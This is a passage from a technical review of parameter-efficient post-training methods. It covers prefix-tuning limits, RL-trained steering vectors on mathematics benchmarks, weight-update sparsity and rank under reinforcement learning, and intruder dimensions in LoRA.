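plus a constant, where $\Gamma$ is a diagonal matrix of trained scales $\gamma_i$. Each scale controls one random rank-1 matrix. There are $d^2$ of them, which is just enough to build any $d\times d$ matrix. TinyLoRA also trains only the sizes of fixed random matrices, but uses far fewer.

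The construction does not reduce the number of trained parameters. A 64 × 64 target matrix has 4,096 entries, and the random network needs 4,096 trained scales to reproduce it, along with 524,288 frozen random weights. If a $d \times d$ target matrix has rank $r$, a random network of width about $dr$ is enough. Giannou and colleagues show that a deeper network with skip connections can replace the wider one.

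### Prefixes and attention

Prefix-tuning trains extra vectors that every attention layer treats as if they came from tokens before the input. A soft prompt adds trained vectors only at the model's input. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) proves that a prefix cannot change the relative attention among the input tokens within its own layer.

With one prefix vector $p$, let $\lambda_i$ be the share of token $i$'s attention that goes to the prefix. All attention to the real tokens shrinks by the factor $1-\lambda_i$. If a token divided its attention 60%, 30% and 10% before, and the prefix takes half, the shares become 30%, 15% and 5%. The head's output changes from $t_i$ to

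$$(1-\lambda_i)\,t_i+\lambda_i\,W_Vp.$$

The prefix therefore adds a fixed vector, $W_Vp$, in an amount that depends on the input, and weakens the original output by the same proportion. This puts it close to the scaled vector in the ordering above. *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (2021) also treats prefixes as adapters that run in parallel with attention. A longer prefix can add a mixture of several fixed vectors, but Petrov and colleagues found that attention mixed the trained vectors in nearly the same proportions on every input.

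A one-layer, one-head transformer learned to sort ten digits in ascending order with 91% accuracy. Full fine-tuning then taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy. A prefix scored 0% on descending order because the head still attended to the smallest numbers first.

Prefixes did much better when the model already had the necessary skills. A model pretrained on four tasks performed one of them at random, but adding a prefix could make it perform any particular one with at least 90% accuracy. In a 40-layer model, a prefix also combined two pretrained skills, sorting and adding 1, with 93% accuracy. But a prefix reached only 1% accuracy on counting how often each digit occurs, which the model had never learned.

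The number of trained parameters does not explain this failure. In a four-layer model, rank-1 LoRA on the MLPs reached 92% accuracy on the counting task, while a prefix with the same number of trained parameters scored 0%. For the single-layer sorting model, the theorem shows that no prefix can produce the attention pattern that full fine-tuning learned. In the deeper models, a suitable prefix may still exist despite the failed runs, because a prefix in one layer can change attention in the next.

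This may also explain an apparent conflict with *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025), which reports that prefixes change attention patterns in language models considerably, and that longer prefixes change them more. A longer prefix can take a larger share of the attention, and lower layers change the inputs to higher layers. Both effects can occur while the ratios within a layer stay fixed. Like the constant vector above, a prefix does not directly give the next layer a new rule for pairing queries with keys.

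### Universal approximation and a given pretrained model

Prefixes also have universality theorems. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) summarises a proof that a transformer with suitable frozen weights can approximate any continuous function on sequences when given the right prefix. One attention head per layer is enough, but the required depth grows in proportion to the sequence length. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) shows that even one attention layer with random weights can approximate any function in a broad class of smooth functions. The soft prompt acts like a table of examples, and the attention layer compares a query with them and returns a weighted average of their values. Greater accuracy requires some combination of a longer prompt, larger prompt vectors and a wider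 layer.

These results do not contradict the limits Petrov and colleagues found. The universality theorems apply when someone can choose the frozen weights, or can make a random network or its prompt as large as the target function requires. In post-training, the developer has one model whose weights and width are already fixed. In the sorting experiment, for instance, the only attention head had already learned to attend to small numbers.

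Making the prompt longer does not always help either. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that, under mild assumptions, every fixed single-layer transformer fails to fit some two-example datasets, whatever the soft prompt. The two examples share a token, and the prompt cannot change the outputs for that token independently in each context. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025), soft prefixes improved a model pretrained to predict flips of coins with random biases, but they could not adapt it optimally to a task with only two possible coins. Changing the weights allowed more flexible adaptation.

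The number of trained parameters also limits what an intervention can express. In the random networks, these parameters have to supply everything specific to the task. In post-training, a few thousand can be enough only if the pretrained weights already supply most of it, as they did when Petrov and colleagues used prefixes to select one of four tasks the model had already learned.

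## Steering vectors trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can train a constant vector at each layer to recover most of full fine-tuning's gain in mathematics, even though such a vector cannot adjust its strength to the input. Sinii and colleagues trained one vector per layer in four models, on either GSM8K or MATH, and compared the results with full fine-tuning and rank-4 LoRA. The table shows each model's percentage accuracy on the dataset it was trained on, with the recovered gain in brackets.

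| Model and dataset | Before training | Full fine-tuning | Steering vectors | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 0.6 | 78.9 | 73.8 (94%) | 76.5 (97%) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GSM8K | 29.3 | 86.5 | 79.9 (88%) | 85.4 (98%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 1.1 | 76.5 | 70.4 (92%) | 74.2 (97%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GSM8K | 66.0 | 87.2 | 87.2 (100%) | 85.4 (91%) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH | 1.5 | 44.5 | 51.4 (116%) | 53.7 (121%) |
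| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 28.7 | 70.4 | 65.3 (88%) | 69.4 (97%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 0.8 | 27.4 | 22.1 (80%) | 24.3 (88%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH | 32.5 | 52.4 | 50.8 (92%) | 50.4 (90%) |

For the two models that start near zero, part of the gain probably comes from learning to box the answer. If Llama-3.1-8B could already solve half of GSM8K but failed to box its answers, the vectors would have recovered 77% of the gain in problem-solving instead of 92%. This matters less for the models that start higher, and their vectors still recovered 88 to 100%.

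The 116% for Qwen2.5-1.5B probably has more to do with full fine-tuning than with steering. Sinii and colleagues suggest that training fewer parameters acts as regularisation. They also acknowledge that they tried only a narrow range of training settings, so full fine-tuning may have done worse than it could have.

A low starting score also makes rewards rare. If a model solves every problem 1% of the time, a group of 16 answers has only a 15% chance of containing a correct one and so giving a training signal. Sinii and colleagues sampled 128 answers per problem for the Llama base model, which would raise that chance to 72%, but 16 were enough for the Instruct version.

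### Where LoRA closes the gap

The LoRA adapters in this experiment changed only the last matrix of each MLP. Like the steering vectors, each adapter therefore added a vector to the residual stream, but this vector could differ from token to token. In Llama-3.1-8B, the adapters had about 2.4 million trained parameters, 18 times as many as the steering vectors.

In Sinii and colleagues' results, LoRA does not always close the gap between steering vectors and full fine-tuning, though they write that it "always bridges the remaining gap." LoRA came within about 1 point of full fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, where steering had fallen 5 to 7 points short. On the Llama base model, it remained 2.3 points short on GSM8K and 3.1 on MATH. On Llama-Instruct, it scored slightly below the steering vectors on both benchmarks. An adapter that responds to the input therefore helped most of these models,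 but steering vectors' inability to do so does not explain every gap.

Sinii and colleagues conclude in the published version of their paper that "millions of adapter weights are unnecessary" for this kind of reasoning, but whether that is true depends on how much the last few benchmark points matter. On the Llama base model, LoRA's extra 2.2 million weights added 3.9 points on GSM8K and 2.3 on MATH.

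### A single vector in a single layer

When every layer has its own vector, it is hard to tell what any one of them does. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (*Small Vectors, Big Effects*, 2026) therefore trained a vector at only one layer at a time, using the DeepScaleR mathematics problems. The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
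| Before training, greedy decoding | 24.8 | 21.5 |
| Before training, sampled | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| Vector at the last layer, sampled | 29.4 | 14.7 |
| Vector at the best layer, sampled | 40.1 | 24.7 |
| Vectors at all layers, sampled | 42.9 | 25.8 |
| Full fine-tuning, sampled | 43.8 | 26.4 |

Measured from the sampled starting scores, the best single vector recovered 87% of the gain on Qwen with 3,584 trained parameters and 88% on Llama with 4,096. Picking the best of about 30 layers by its benchmark score makes these figures slightly too high, but many other layers came close.

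Much of the gain disappears under greedy decoding, where the model always picks its most probable token. Switching the untrained Llama model from sampling to greedy decoding raises its score by 9.8 points, two thirds of what full fine-tuning adds when both models sample. For Qwen, the switch provides about a third of the fine-tuning gain. So reinforcement learning improves scores here partly by making the model's answers less random. When both the trained and untrained Qwen models decode greedily, the all-layer vectors recover 84% of full fine-tuning's gain, compared with 97% under sampling.

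The choice of layer can matter a great deal. On Qwen, vectors at layers 23 and 24 scored about 21, while those at neighbouring layers scored 35 to 38. Sinii and colleagues traced the low scores to the normalisation at the start of layer 25. They found that a vector inserted just after this normalisation scored almost as well as one trained at layer 25. The low-scoring vectors had as many trained parameters as the others, so parameter count cannot explain the difference.

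Sinii and colleagues tested whether an early vector works by turning into a later layer's vector as it passes through the network. They measured how each vector shifted the residual stream at every later layer, and found that the shift soon became nearly perpendicular to the vector trained at that layer. By the end of the Qwen network, the vectors from all layers except the last produced similar average shifts, with cosines of at least 0.75. The last layer's vector pointed in a different direction, with a cosine of around 0.21 to the others.

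### The first token

The last-layer vector has no later layers to act through, so it can only change the scores for the next token. Sinii and colleagues measured its effect in Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 1,000 prompts and found the largest increase in probability for "To" as the first token of the answer.

The vector acts at every token, but the softmax makes its effect depend on how likely "To" already was. Raising the score for "To" by 3, for example, multiplies its odds by about 20. This lifts a probability of 10% to 69%, but a probability of 0.001%, as "To" might have in the middle of an equation, rises to only 0.02%.

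Sinii and colleagues then appended "To" to each prompt and ran the untrained model without a vector. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points under both greedy decoding and sampling, about three quarters of the gain from the last-layer vector. The increase was more than a third of the gain from full fine-tuning under sampling and about half under greedy decoding. The experiment does not show why the word helps, but an answer that opens with "To" may be more likely to continue with worked steps.

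The effect was weaker in Llama, where the last-layer vector recovered only a fifth of the gain and favoured "Step". Under greedy decoding, adding "Step" to the prompt worked better than the vector, perhaps because the vector also disturbs later tokens while the prefix acts only once. Vectors trained on a different dataset favoured the same two words.

### The second-to-last layer

A vector at Qwen's second-to-last layer scored 36.9, which is 77% of full fine-tuning's gain, even though it can act through only one remaining block. Sinii and colleagues added the vector at different points in that block to see which parts mattered. Its benefit fell to about that of the last-layer vector when it skipped the whole block, but it kept more than half of its gain when it skipped only attention and entered just before the MLP.

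They recovered the rest by adding the vector to the input of the value matrix in a single attention head. This leaves the attention pattern unchanged. If token $i$ gives token $j$ the attention weight $A_{ij}$, then, leaving out normalisation, the head's weighted average becomes

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\,W_V(h_j+s)=\sum_j A_{ij}\,W_Vh_j+W_Vs,$$

because the weights for each token sum to 1. The head therefore adds another constant vector, whatever it attends to, and a vector placed directly before the MLP could do the same job. When the team trained one there, it scored 38.8.

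So this vector acts through the last block's MLP and the unembedding, not by changing which tokens that block attends to. It favours "To" at the start, words such as "calculations" over "solution" later on, and tokens that begin a new line or a comment in Python code. In Llama, the corresponding vector also kept about 70% of its gain without attention, but no single head accounted for the rest. The best single vectors usually came from the middle layers, and Sinii and colleagues have not yet explained how those work.

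### Moving vectors between related models

If a steering vector acts on directions that two models share, it should help both. Sinii and colleagues took the all-layer vectors trained on one model and added them to other models of the same family and size. The table shows average scores on the same six benchmarks.

| Receiving model | No vectors | Vectors from base | Vectors from Instruct | Vectors from Math |
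|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5 | 22.7 | 9.0 | 7.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 13.4 | 23.2 | 23.8 | 16.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 11.3 | 19.5 | 16.1 | 34.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.0 | 36.4 | 20.8 | 30.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 35.8 | 37.5 | 38.9 | 34.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 14.3 | 23.4 | 15.8 | 42.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.9 | 9.2 | 3.2 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, plain-text template | 3.3 | 17.0 | 21.8 | – |
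| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, chat template | 11.8 | 11.7 | 26.1 | – |

Steering vectors trained on one model usually help another, but often much less than the second model's own vectors. The best transfer is from the base model to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which gets 94% of the gain that its own vectors give. The 7-billion-weight Instruct model had only 3 points to gain, so we can conclude little from its results.

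The Llama result depends on the template, the fixed text placed around each question. The main comparison used the base model's plain-text template for both models, and vectors transferred from the base model to Llama-Instruct produced 74% of the possible gain. With a chat template, Llama-Instruct starts 8.5 points higher and the transferred vectors no longer help. The vectors may have mainly helped Llama-Instruct handle an unfamiliar prompt format.

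Steering vectors made without reinforcement learning can also fail to transfer. Liu and Sreedhar, in *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, found that a direction controlling cognitive biases in an instruction-tuned model does not transfer cleanly to a related model trained to reason.

### Training without correct answers

Reinforcement learning can also train steering vectors with a reward that doesn't require known correct answers. Vakada, Li and Ji (2026), in *Label-Free Steering*, sampled 32 to 64 answers to each problem and rewarded those that agreed with the most common one. They trained one bias vector in each of 28 layers, for a total of 100,352 parameters. They trained and tested on the same 500 problems, MATH-500, following earlier work on this kind of reward.

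| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.9% | 56.0% |
| Majority vote, no training | 73.4% | 65.5% |
| Steering vectors, majority-vote reward | 76.7% | 79.5% |
| Steering vectors, correct answers as reward | 75.5% | 77.3% |
| Full fine-tuning, majority-vote reward | 77.0% | 83.8% |
| Full fine-tuning, correct answers as reward | 87.9% | 85.1% |

With the majority-vote reward, the vectors recovered 99% and 85% of the gain from full fine-tuning with the same reward. However, this weaker reward also reduces full fine-tuning's gain. Compared with full fine-tuning on correct answers, the same vectors recovered 73% and 81%. Using correct answers instead of majority votes made no clear difference to the vectors, but it added 11 points to full fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-7B. Some of those points may come from memorised answers, because the test problems were also the training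 problems.

The vectors did more than memorise, since they also improved accuracy on 4,500 other MATH problems. Qwen2.5-7B gained 24.6 points, reaching 70.9%, and the Math version gained 22.9 points, reaching 75.4%. Vakada and colleagues do not report full fine-tuning's score on these problems, so the share of its gain that the vectors recovered there is unknown.

Much of the improvement on Qwen2.5-7B may come from making the model give its most common answer more consistently. Taking a majority vote over many answers from the model without the vectors produces 89% of the vectors' gain, compared with only 41% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

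The reward reinforces mistakes when the most common answer is wrong. In a version for images, the model learned to answer "0" to all 49 questions about the age gap between two people in a photograph. In an audio test, about two thirds of a 3.5-point gain came from one type of question, which involved counting words with certain sounds. Vakada and colleagues found no evidence that the model had learned to count them.

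#### Comparing adapters of the same size

Vakada and colleagues also compared steering vectors with LoRA under the majority-vote reward. The vectors beat LoRA adapters of the same size on all six combinations of model and benchmark. They also beat rank-16 adapters, which have 50 times as many parameters. These comparisons put LoRA at a disadvantage. The smallest adapters changed only query matrices, and the sizes of the larger ones are consistent with changing only two attention matrices per layer. The steering vectors acted on the output of the MLPs, where Thinking Machines had found LoRA to work best.

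A third adapter of the same size added a vector scaled by the input, with no constant part. On Qwen2.5-7B it averaged 73.9% at its best step but ended at 67.0%, with large differences between seeds. The adapter could evidently perform better than it did at the end of training, so the drop is a failure of training rather than expressivity.

To explain why some small adapters train better than others, Vakada and colleagues look at the gradient $g$ of the reward objective $J$ over all the numbers that training could change. If training can move only within a subspace $S$, and $P_Sg$ is the part of the gradient inside it, then a small enough step of size $\eta$ improves the objective by at least

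$$\frac{\eta}{2}\,\|P_Sg\|^2.$$

The number of dimensions in $S$ does not appear in the bound. Vakada and colleagues tested the idea on vectors of 3,584 numbers each, at nine layers. Layers with larger gradients before training generally reached higher accuracy afterward, with a rank correlation of 0.92. But the bound covers only one step of plain gradient ascent. The experiments used AdamW, whose step size depends little on the size of the gradient, so the correlation needs further explanation.

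### Steering with a reasoning model's help

Other experiments try to make a base model behave like an existing reasoning model. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) built a hybrid of the two. They first used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each activation as a combination of a few learned directions, to sort sentences from the reasoning model's answers into 5 to 15 categories, such as stating an intermediate result. They then trained one steering vector per category to make the base model predict the reasoning model's next token.

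The base model generates the answer while the reasoning model processes the same text. When both predict the same next token, the hybrid outputs that token. When their predictions differ, the reasoning model's activations determine a category, and the hybrid adds the matching vector to the base model. A small network sets the vector's strength.

Venhoff and colleagues tested nine pairs of models. For the four reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning alone, the hybrid recovered an average of 76% of the gap between the two models over three mathematics benchmarks. For four models trained by SFT on answers from DeepSeek-R1, they give an average of 11%, which falls to 8% when all three benchmarks count equally. Comparing reasoning models that share the Qwen2.5-32B base gives a fairer picture:

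| Reasoning model | Training | Base model on MATH-500 | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| R1-Distill-32B | SFT | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | SFT, then reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

The difference supports the idea that reinforcement learning stays closer to what the base model already does. But Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their method of training the vectors may suit SFT models less well.

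The 76% is not comparable with the recovered gains of ordinary adapters, because the hybrid needs the finished reasoning model at every token to determine where to steer and which vector to use. If the hybrid copied the reasoning model's token at every disagreement, it would reproduce that model's greedy answer exactly. Knowing the positions is therefore valuable in itself. In a test with two of the models, steering at random positions reduced the share of the gap recovered from about 77% to below zero for the smaller model and to 28% for the larger one. Choosing a random category reduced it to between 20 and 28%, and random vectors made both models worse.

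For most of the models trained by reinforcement learning, the hybrid steers only 5 to 9% of tokens, and for the largest it steers 12%. Even so few interventions may carry enough information to supply correct answers, although Venhoff and colleagues argue that they cannot. In a 1,000-token response with 60 steered tokens, the choice of positions can carry about 330 bits, and the choice among 15 categories at each position can carry another 230, far more than a typical final answer of a few digits requires. This calculation doesn't show that the steering supplies answers, but it does show that the small number of steered tokens doesn't rule it out.

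Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, study backtracking, in which a model drops its current line of reasoning and tries another. They ran the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on answers written by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of the same model trained by SFT to reason. They averaged the base model's activations about 8 to 13 tokens before the places where GPT-4o had marked backtracking, then subtracted the base model's overall average activation.

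Adding the resulting vector to the reasoning model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often. Adding it to the base model did not, even though the vector came from the base model's activations. A vector computed from the reasoning model pointed in a similar direction (cosine about 0.74) and didn't make the base model backtrack either. The base model therefore represents something related to backtracking, but SFT seems to have changed what later layers do with it. Ward and colleagues tested only this pair of models and did not measure accuracy. Venhoff and colleagues included the same pair in their tests, and their hybrid scored 44.0% on GSM8K, slightly below the base model's 45.6%.

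## How the weights change, and what equal scores conceal

Steering vectors and small adapters limit in advance what training can change. Full fine-tuning has no such limit, so its updates show whether post-training makes a simple change even when it doesn't have to. Updates from reinforcement learning can look sparse, full-rank or nearly rank-1, depending on how researchers measure them. Models with the same benchmark score can also differ in their weights, and some of these differences are linked to how much a model forgets.

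### How much of the sparsity is rounding

Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning left 68.5 to 96% of a model's weights unchanged, compared with 6 to 15% for SFT. They count DPO and similar preference methods as reinforcement learning. They attribute the difference mainly to how close the training data are to what the model already writes. SFT on the model's own correct answers left 91% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar text left about 7% unchanged.

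Much of this sparsity comes from how computers store the weights. Most models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.01, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00006 apart, so a stored weight of that size changes only after training has moved it by about 0.00003. At a learning rate of 0.000003, which is typical for reinforcement learning, that takes about ten steps in the same direction.

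In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) measured this effect in five models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. At each step, about 99% of the weights had a nonzero gradient, yet about 99% kept the same bfloat16 value. The small changes still add up, because the trainer keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports the same pattern in a 30-billion-weight model under five reinforcement learning setups. There too, the sparsity appears when the trainer rounds its 32-bit weights, not in the 32-bit update itself.

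More weights change over a whole training run. The tolerance of 0.00001 that Mukherjee and colleagues used also hides real changes in small weights. A weight of 0.0001 could change by 10% and still count as unchanged. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead counts any change in the stored bfloat16 value.

| Starting model | Training | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | SFT | 0.6% |
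| Qwen3-8B-Base | GRPO | 79.9% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | SFT | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | GRPO | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | GRPO (DeepScaleR) | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Longer reinforcement learning (ProRL-v2) | 36.3% |

Reinforcement learning still leaves far more weights unchanged than SFT, but it tends to use lower learning rates. Cai and colleagues, for example, used a rate ten times higher for SFT. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate for reinforcement learning, most of the sparsity disappeared. They also cite *RL's Razor* (2026), in which Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found that storing the weights in 32 bits removes most of the sparsity without improving task performance. The sparsity is therefore poor evidence that reinforcement learning needs to change only a few weights.

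Mukherjee and colleagues tested this more directly. They recorded which weights changed during full fine-tuning, then trained again from the start with all other weights frozen. Average scores were 1.6 points higher than full fine-tuning for DPO and 2.4 points higher for PRIME, a reinforcement learning method that also rewards intermediate steps. The two versions of each model had identical values for 94% of their weights with DPO and 90.5% with PRIME, and for all of them if differences of up to 0.0001 are ignored. That last comparison is weak because many of the updates may themselves be smaller than 0.0001, in which case the untrained model would also look nearly identical.

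The retraining experiment suggests that the unchanged weights don't need to be trained, but it doesn't provide a small adapter. In the published PRIME model, 23% of the weights changed, or roughly 1.6 billion, and identifying them took a full training run.

### Why a sparse update can have full rank

Rounding can also help explain why these sparse updates have nearly full rank. For example, if rounding removes every change smaller than 2, a rank-1 update with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) becomes one with rows (0, 2) and (2, 4). The new update is sparser, but its rank is 2 because neither row is a multiple of the other. In a large matrix, removing thousands of small changes can raise the rank to nearly the maximum.

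The update probably has high rank before rounding too, because its gradient sums contributions from thousands of tokens and Adam then rescales each entry separately. High rank is therefore weak evidence that the useful part of the change is complicated. Researchers have to remove components of the update and test the model again to find out how complicated that part is.

### A single component, made five times stronger

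Cai and colleagues found that a single small component of the update preserves nearly all of the reasoning gain. In a run with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, this component had 19.3% of the update's norm on average, or about 4% of its squared norm.

Cai and colleagues rescale the largest component to the norm of the whole update, which makes it about five times as strong as it was after training. Accuracy peaked at around 70% of that strength, more than three times the original. The experiment therefore shows that a larger step in one direction can replace the rest of the update, not that the rest is useless. Other large components, tested one at a time, also improved reasoning substantially, though less than the largest.

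The rank-1 models resemble the fully trained ones in more than mathematics scores. On one geometry problem, both opened with "Alright, I have this geometry problem in front of me", while the base model began differently. Cai and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-weight model by having it play a simplified form of poker against itself. The rank-1 version won 62% of games against another company's model, and the fully trained version won 65%.

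The same procedure fails after SFT, where the rank-1 model kept only 2.5% of the fully trained model's accuracy on MATH-500. Cai and colleagues take this as evidence that rank-1 dominance is special to reinforcement learning. But that score is far below the untrained model's, so adding the component must have damaged the model. The SFT update had a norm of 10.75, about a thousand times that of the DAPO update, and its largest component had to be scaled up 13-fold. The failure may therefore be due as much to the size of the change as to its structure. It would be fairer to test the SFT component at several strengths, as Cai and colleagues did for reinforcement learning.

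Cai and colleagues also use the largest component to shorten training. Their method, AlphaRL, fits a line relating the component in early checkpoints to accuracy, then solves for the component that should give the final accuracy. Applied after 40% of a DAPO run on Qwen3-8B-Base, it raised the average score on six benchmarks from 46.3 to 53.3, compared with 53.4 for the full run. It closed about two thirds of the gap to the full run with GRPO, and about half with a third algorithm. The method expresses accuracy as a share of the fully trained model's, so a developer who uses it to avoid a full run first has to guess what accuracy that run would reach.

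### Forecasting the rest of a training run

Wei and colleagues forecast the final weights without using accuracy. Their method, RELEX, works as follows:

1. Train all the weights with GRPO for 75 of the planned 500 steps, saving a copy after every step.
2. For each weight matrix, use SVD to find the one direction that best describes all 75 changes from the starting weights.
3. Measure how far each saved copy has moved in that direction, and fit a straight line to these 75 numbers.
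4. Read the line at step 500, multiply the direction by that value, and add the result to the starting weights.

| Accuracy on MATH | Base model | RELEX | Full 500 steps | Share of training used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2% | 71.6% | 71.5% | 15% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 64.0% | 85.6% | 85.5% | 15% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 73.9% | 87.4% | 88.5% | 20% |

The match is close, but most of the gain comes early in training. With a 75-step window, the forecasts for step 100 already recovered 84%, 73% and 67% of the full run's gain on the three models. Of the four windows that Wei and colleagues tried, the 75-step one also gave the two smaller models their highest accuracy at step 500. On the 4-billion-weight model, lengthening the window to 125 steps lowered that accuracy from 85.6% to 83.7%.

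Forecasts can also fail badly at longer range. A forecast of Qwen3-8B-Base at step 1,000 scored 22.7% when made from a 50-step window, far below the untrained model, and 85.6% when made from a 125-step window. Chen, Qian and colleagues argue in *Low-Rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration* (2026) that the rank-1 part of the update need not change linearly, and they train a predictor that can follow a curve. Wei and colleagues found that a small neural network did about as well as their straight line, and that a cubic polynomial reduced accuracy at step 500 to 0.1%.

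One direction dominates the path, but this is weaker evidence of simple training than it seems, because a random walk would produce a similar result. In the matrix that Wei and colleagues show, the leading direction accounts for 81.4% of the variance among the first five. If every training step went in a new random direction in a space with millions of dimensions, the squared singular values of the path would be in the proportions 1, 1/9, 1/25, 1/49 and 1/81. The leading direction would then account for 84% of the variance among these five. A straight line would also fit the random walk's movement along that direction well, with an $R^2$ of about 0.96, compared with over 0.98 for most matrices in the experiment.

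A random walk in the weights would not teach a model to solve mathematics problems. The better evidence is that moving the weights further in the same direction kept improving accuracy for a few hundred steps beyond the window.

RELEX does not produce a small adapter. Each direction is as large as the matrix it describes, and finding it requires training all the weights for dozens of steps. Cai and colleagues' components are small enough to store as rank-1 LoRA adapters, but they too came from full fine-tuning. Their result shows that good rank-1 adapters exist, while the evidence that LoRA training can find them comes from the successful rank-1 training runs.

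### Where reinforcement learning changes the weights

Two models can do equally well at mathematics and still have very different weights. Zhu and colleagues compared two versions of Qwen3-14B-Base with matched mathematics scores, one trained by SFT and the other by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning barely changed the largest singular values of the weight matrices and barely rotated the matching singular vectors, while SFT changed both much more.

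Zhu and colleagues explain this partly by how little each step of reinforcement learning changes the model's outputs. For a small weight change $\Delta$, the KL divergence between the old and new output distributions is approximately

$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx \tfrac12\,\Delta^\top F\,\Delta,$$

where the matrix $F$, the Fisher information, measures how sensitive the outputs are to each direction of change. Suppose a step may change the outputs by at most 0.005. In a direction where $F$ is 100, the weights can move by 0.01, and in one where $F$ is 0.01 they can move by 1. A limit on the change in outputs therefore allows large movements only where the outputs are insensitive. But this limit applies to each step separately, so it doesn't by itself keep a run of thousands of steps close to the base model.

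Zhu and colleagues also propose that reinforcement learning avoids principal weights, the largest entries in a matrix after it is reduced to its main singular components. In their data, the weights that changed overlapped with principal weights less than chance would predict. Separate runs from the same base model also tended to change the same weights. In one layer's query matrix, the overlap between runs was 0.58, compared with 0.43 expected by chance. When they rearranged some layers without changing the model's outputs, the overlap in those layers fell to chance level.

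Rounding could produce part of this pattern. Principal weights tend to be large, and a large weight needs a larger change before its stored bfloat16 value changes. Runs that start from the same model also share the same small weights, whose stored values change most easily, and rotating a layer changes which weights are small. Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding only amplifies a real preference, and they find that small weights changed more often than chance. Comparing singular vectors doesn't require counting changed weights, but the result still depends on the size of the update, since a smaller update will usually rotate singular vectors less whatever its direction. Comparing SFT and reinforcement learning updates scaled to the same norm would separate the effect of size from that of direction.

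Zhu and colleagues' theory predicts that PiSSA should suit reinforcement learning badly, because it starts from the largest singular components of each matrix. To test this, they trained PiSSA and ordinary LoRA on the 1.5-billion-weight DeepSeek distillation at three ranks and three learning rates. PiSSA had no clear advantage in any setting, and it often collapsed early at the higher learning rates. These results agree with the theory, but PiSSA's need for a lower learning rate than LoRA could also explain them.

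### Intruder dimensions

LoRA and full fine-tuning can also leave different marks on the weights when they reach the same score. Shuttleworth and colleagues compare the singular vectors of each weight matrix before and after training. Let $x_1, x_2, \dots$ be the singular vectors of the original matrix. A singular vector $y$ of the trained matrix is an intruder dimension if it resembles none of them:

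$$\max_i\,|\cos(y, x_i)| < \epsilon.$$

Shuttleworth and colleagues tried a range of values for the threshold $\epsilon$. They usually checked the ten singular vectors with the largest singular values in each matrix.

A vector can be nearly perpendicular to every member of a set that spans the whole space, because it can be a mixture of all of them. If it contains 4,096 perpendicular directions in equal amounts, its cosine with each is only 1/64.

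A low-rank update creates an intruder when it adds a strong component in a direction unrelated to the matrix's own. Full fine-tuning can make an update with the same norm without creating one, because it can spread the update over many directions. Suppose a new component becomes an intruder at size 1. A single component of size 2 would be an intruder, but 400 equal, perpendicular components with the same combined norm would each have size 0.1, so none of them would be.

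Shuttleworth and colleagues examined the Llama-2-7B models that Biderman and colleagues had trained on code and mathematics, and trained RoBERTa-base on six classification tasks themselves. LoRA models had intruders at ranks up to at least 256 for Llama and 16 for RoBERTa, while fully fine-tuned models had almost none. At rank 2,048, a Llama model trained on mathematics had no intruders and looked much like the fully fine-tuned version. AdaLoRA, LoRA+, PiSSA and VeRA also produced intruders.

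The scale factor $\alpha$ also matters. When Shuttleworth and colleagues set it to twice the rank, as is common, intruders became rarer at high rank. When they fixed it at 8, intruders appeared even at very high ranks and the models forgot more, although task accuracy was the same.

### Whether intruders cause forgetting

LoRA usually forgets less than full fine-tuning, even at equal task accuracy. Biderman and colleagues measured forgetting by averaging scores on HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ARC-Challenge, which test common sense and basic science. Shuttleworth and colleagues measured RoBERTa's loss on a sample of pretraining text and found that LoRA's advantage depends on the learning rate. At high rates, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning.

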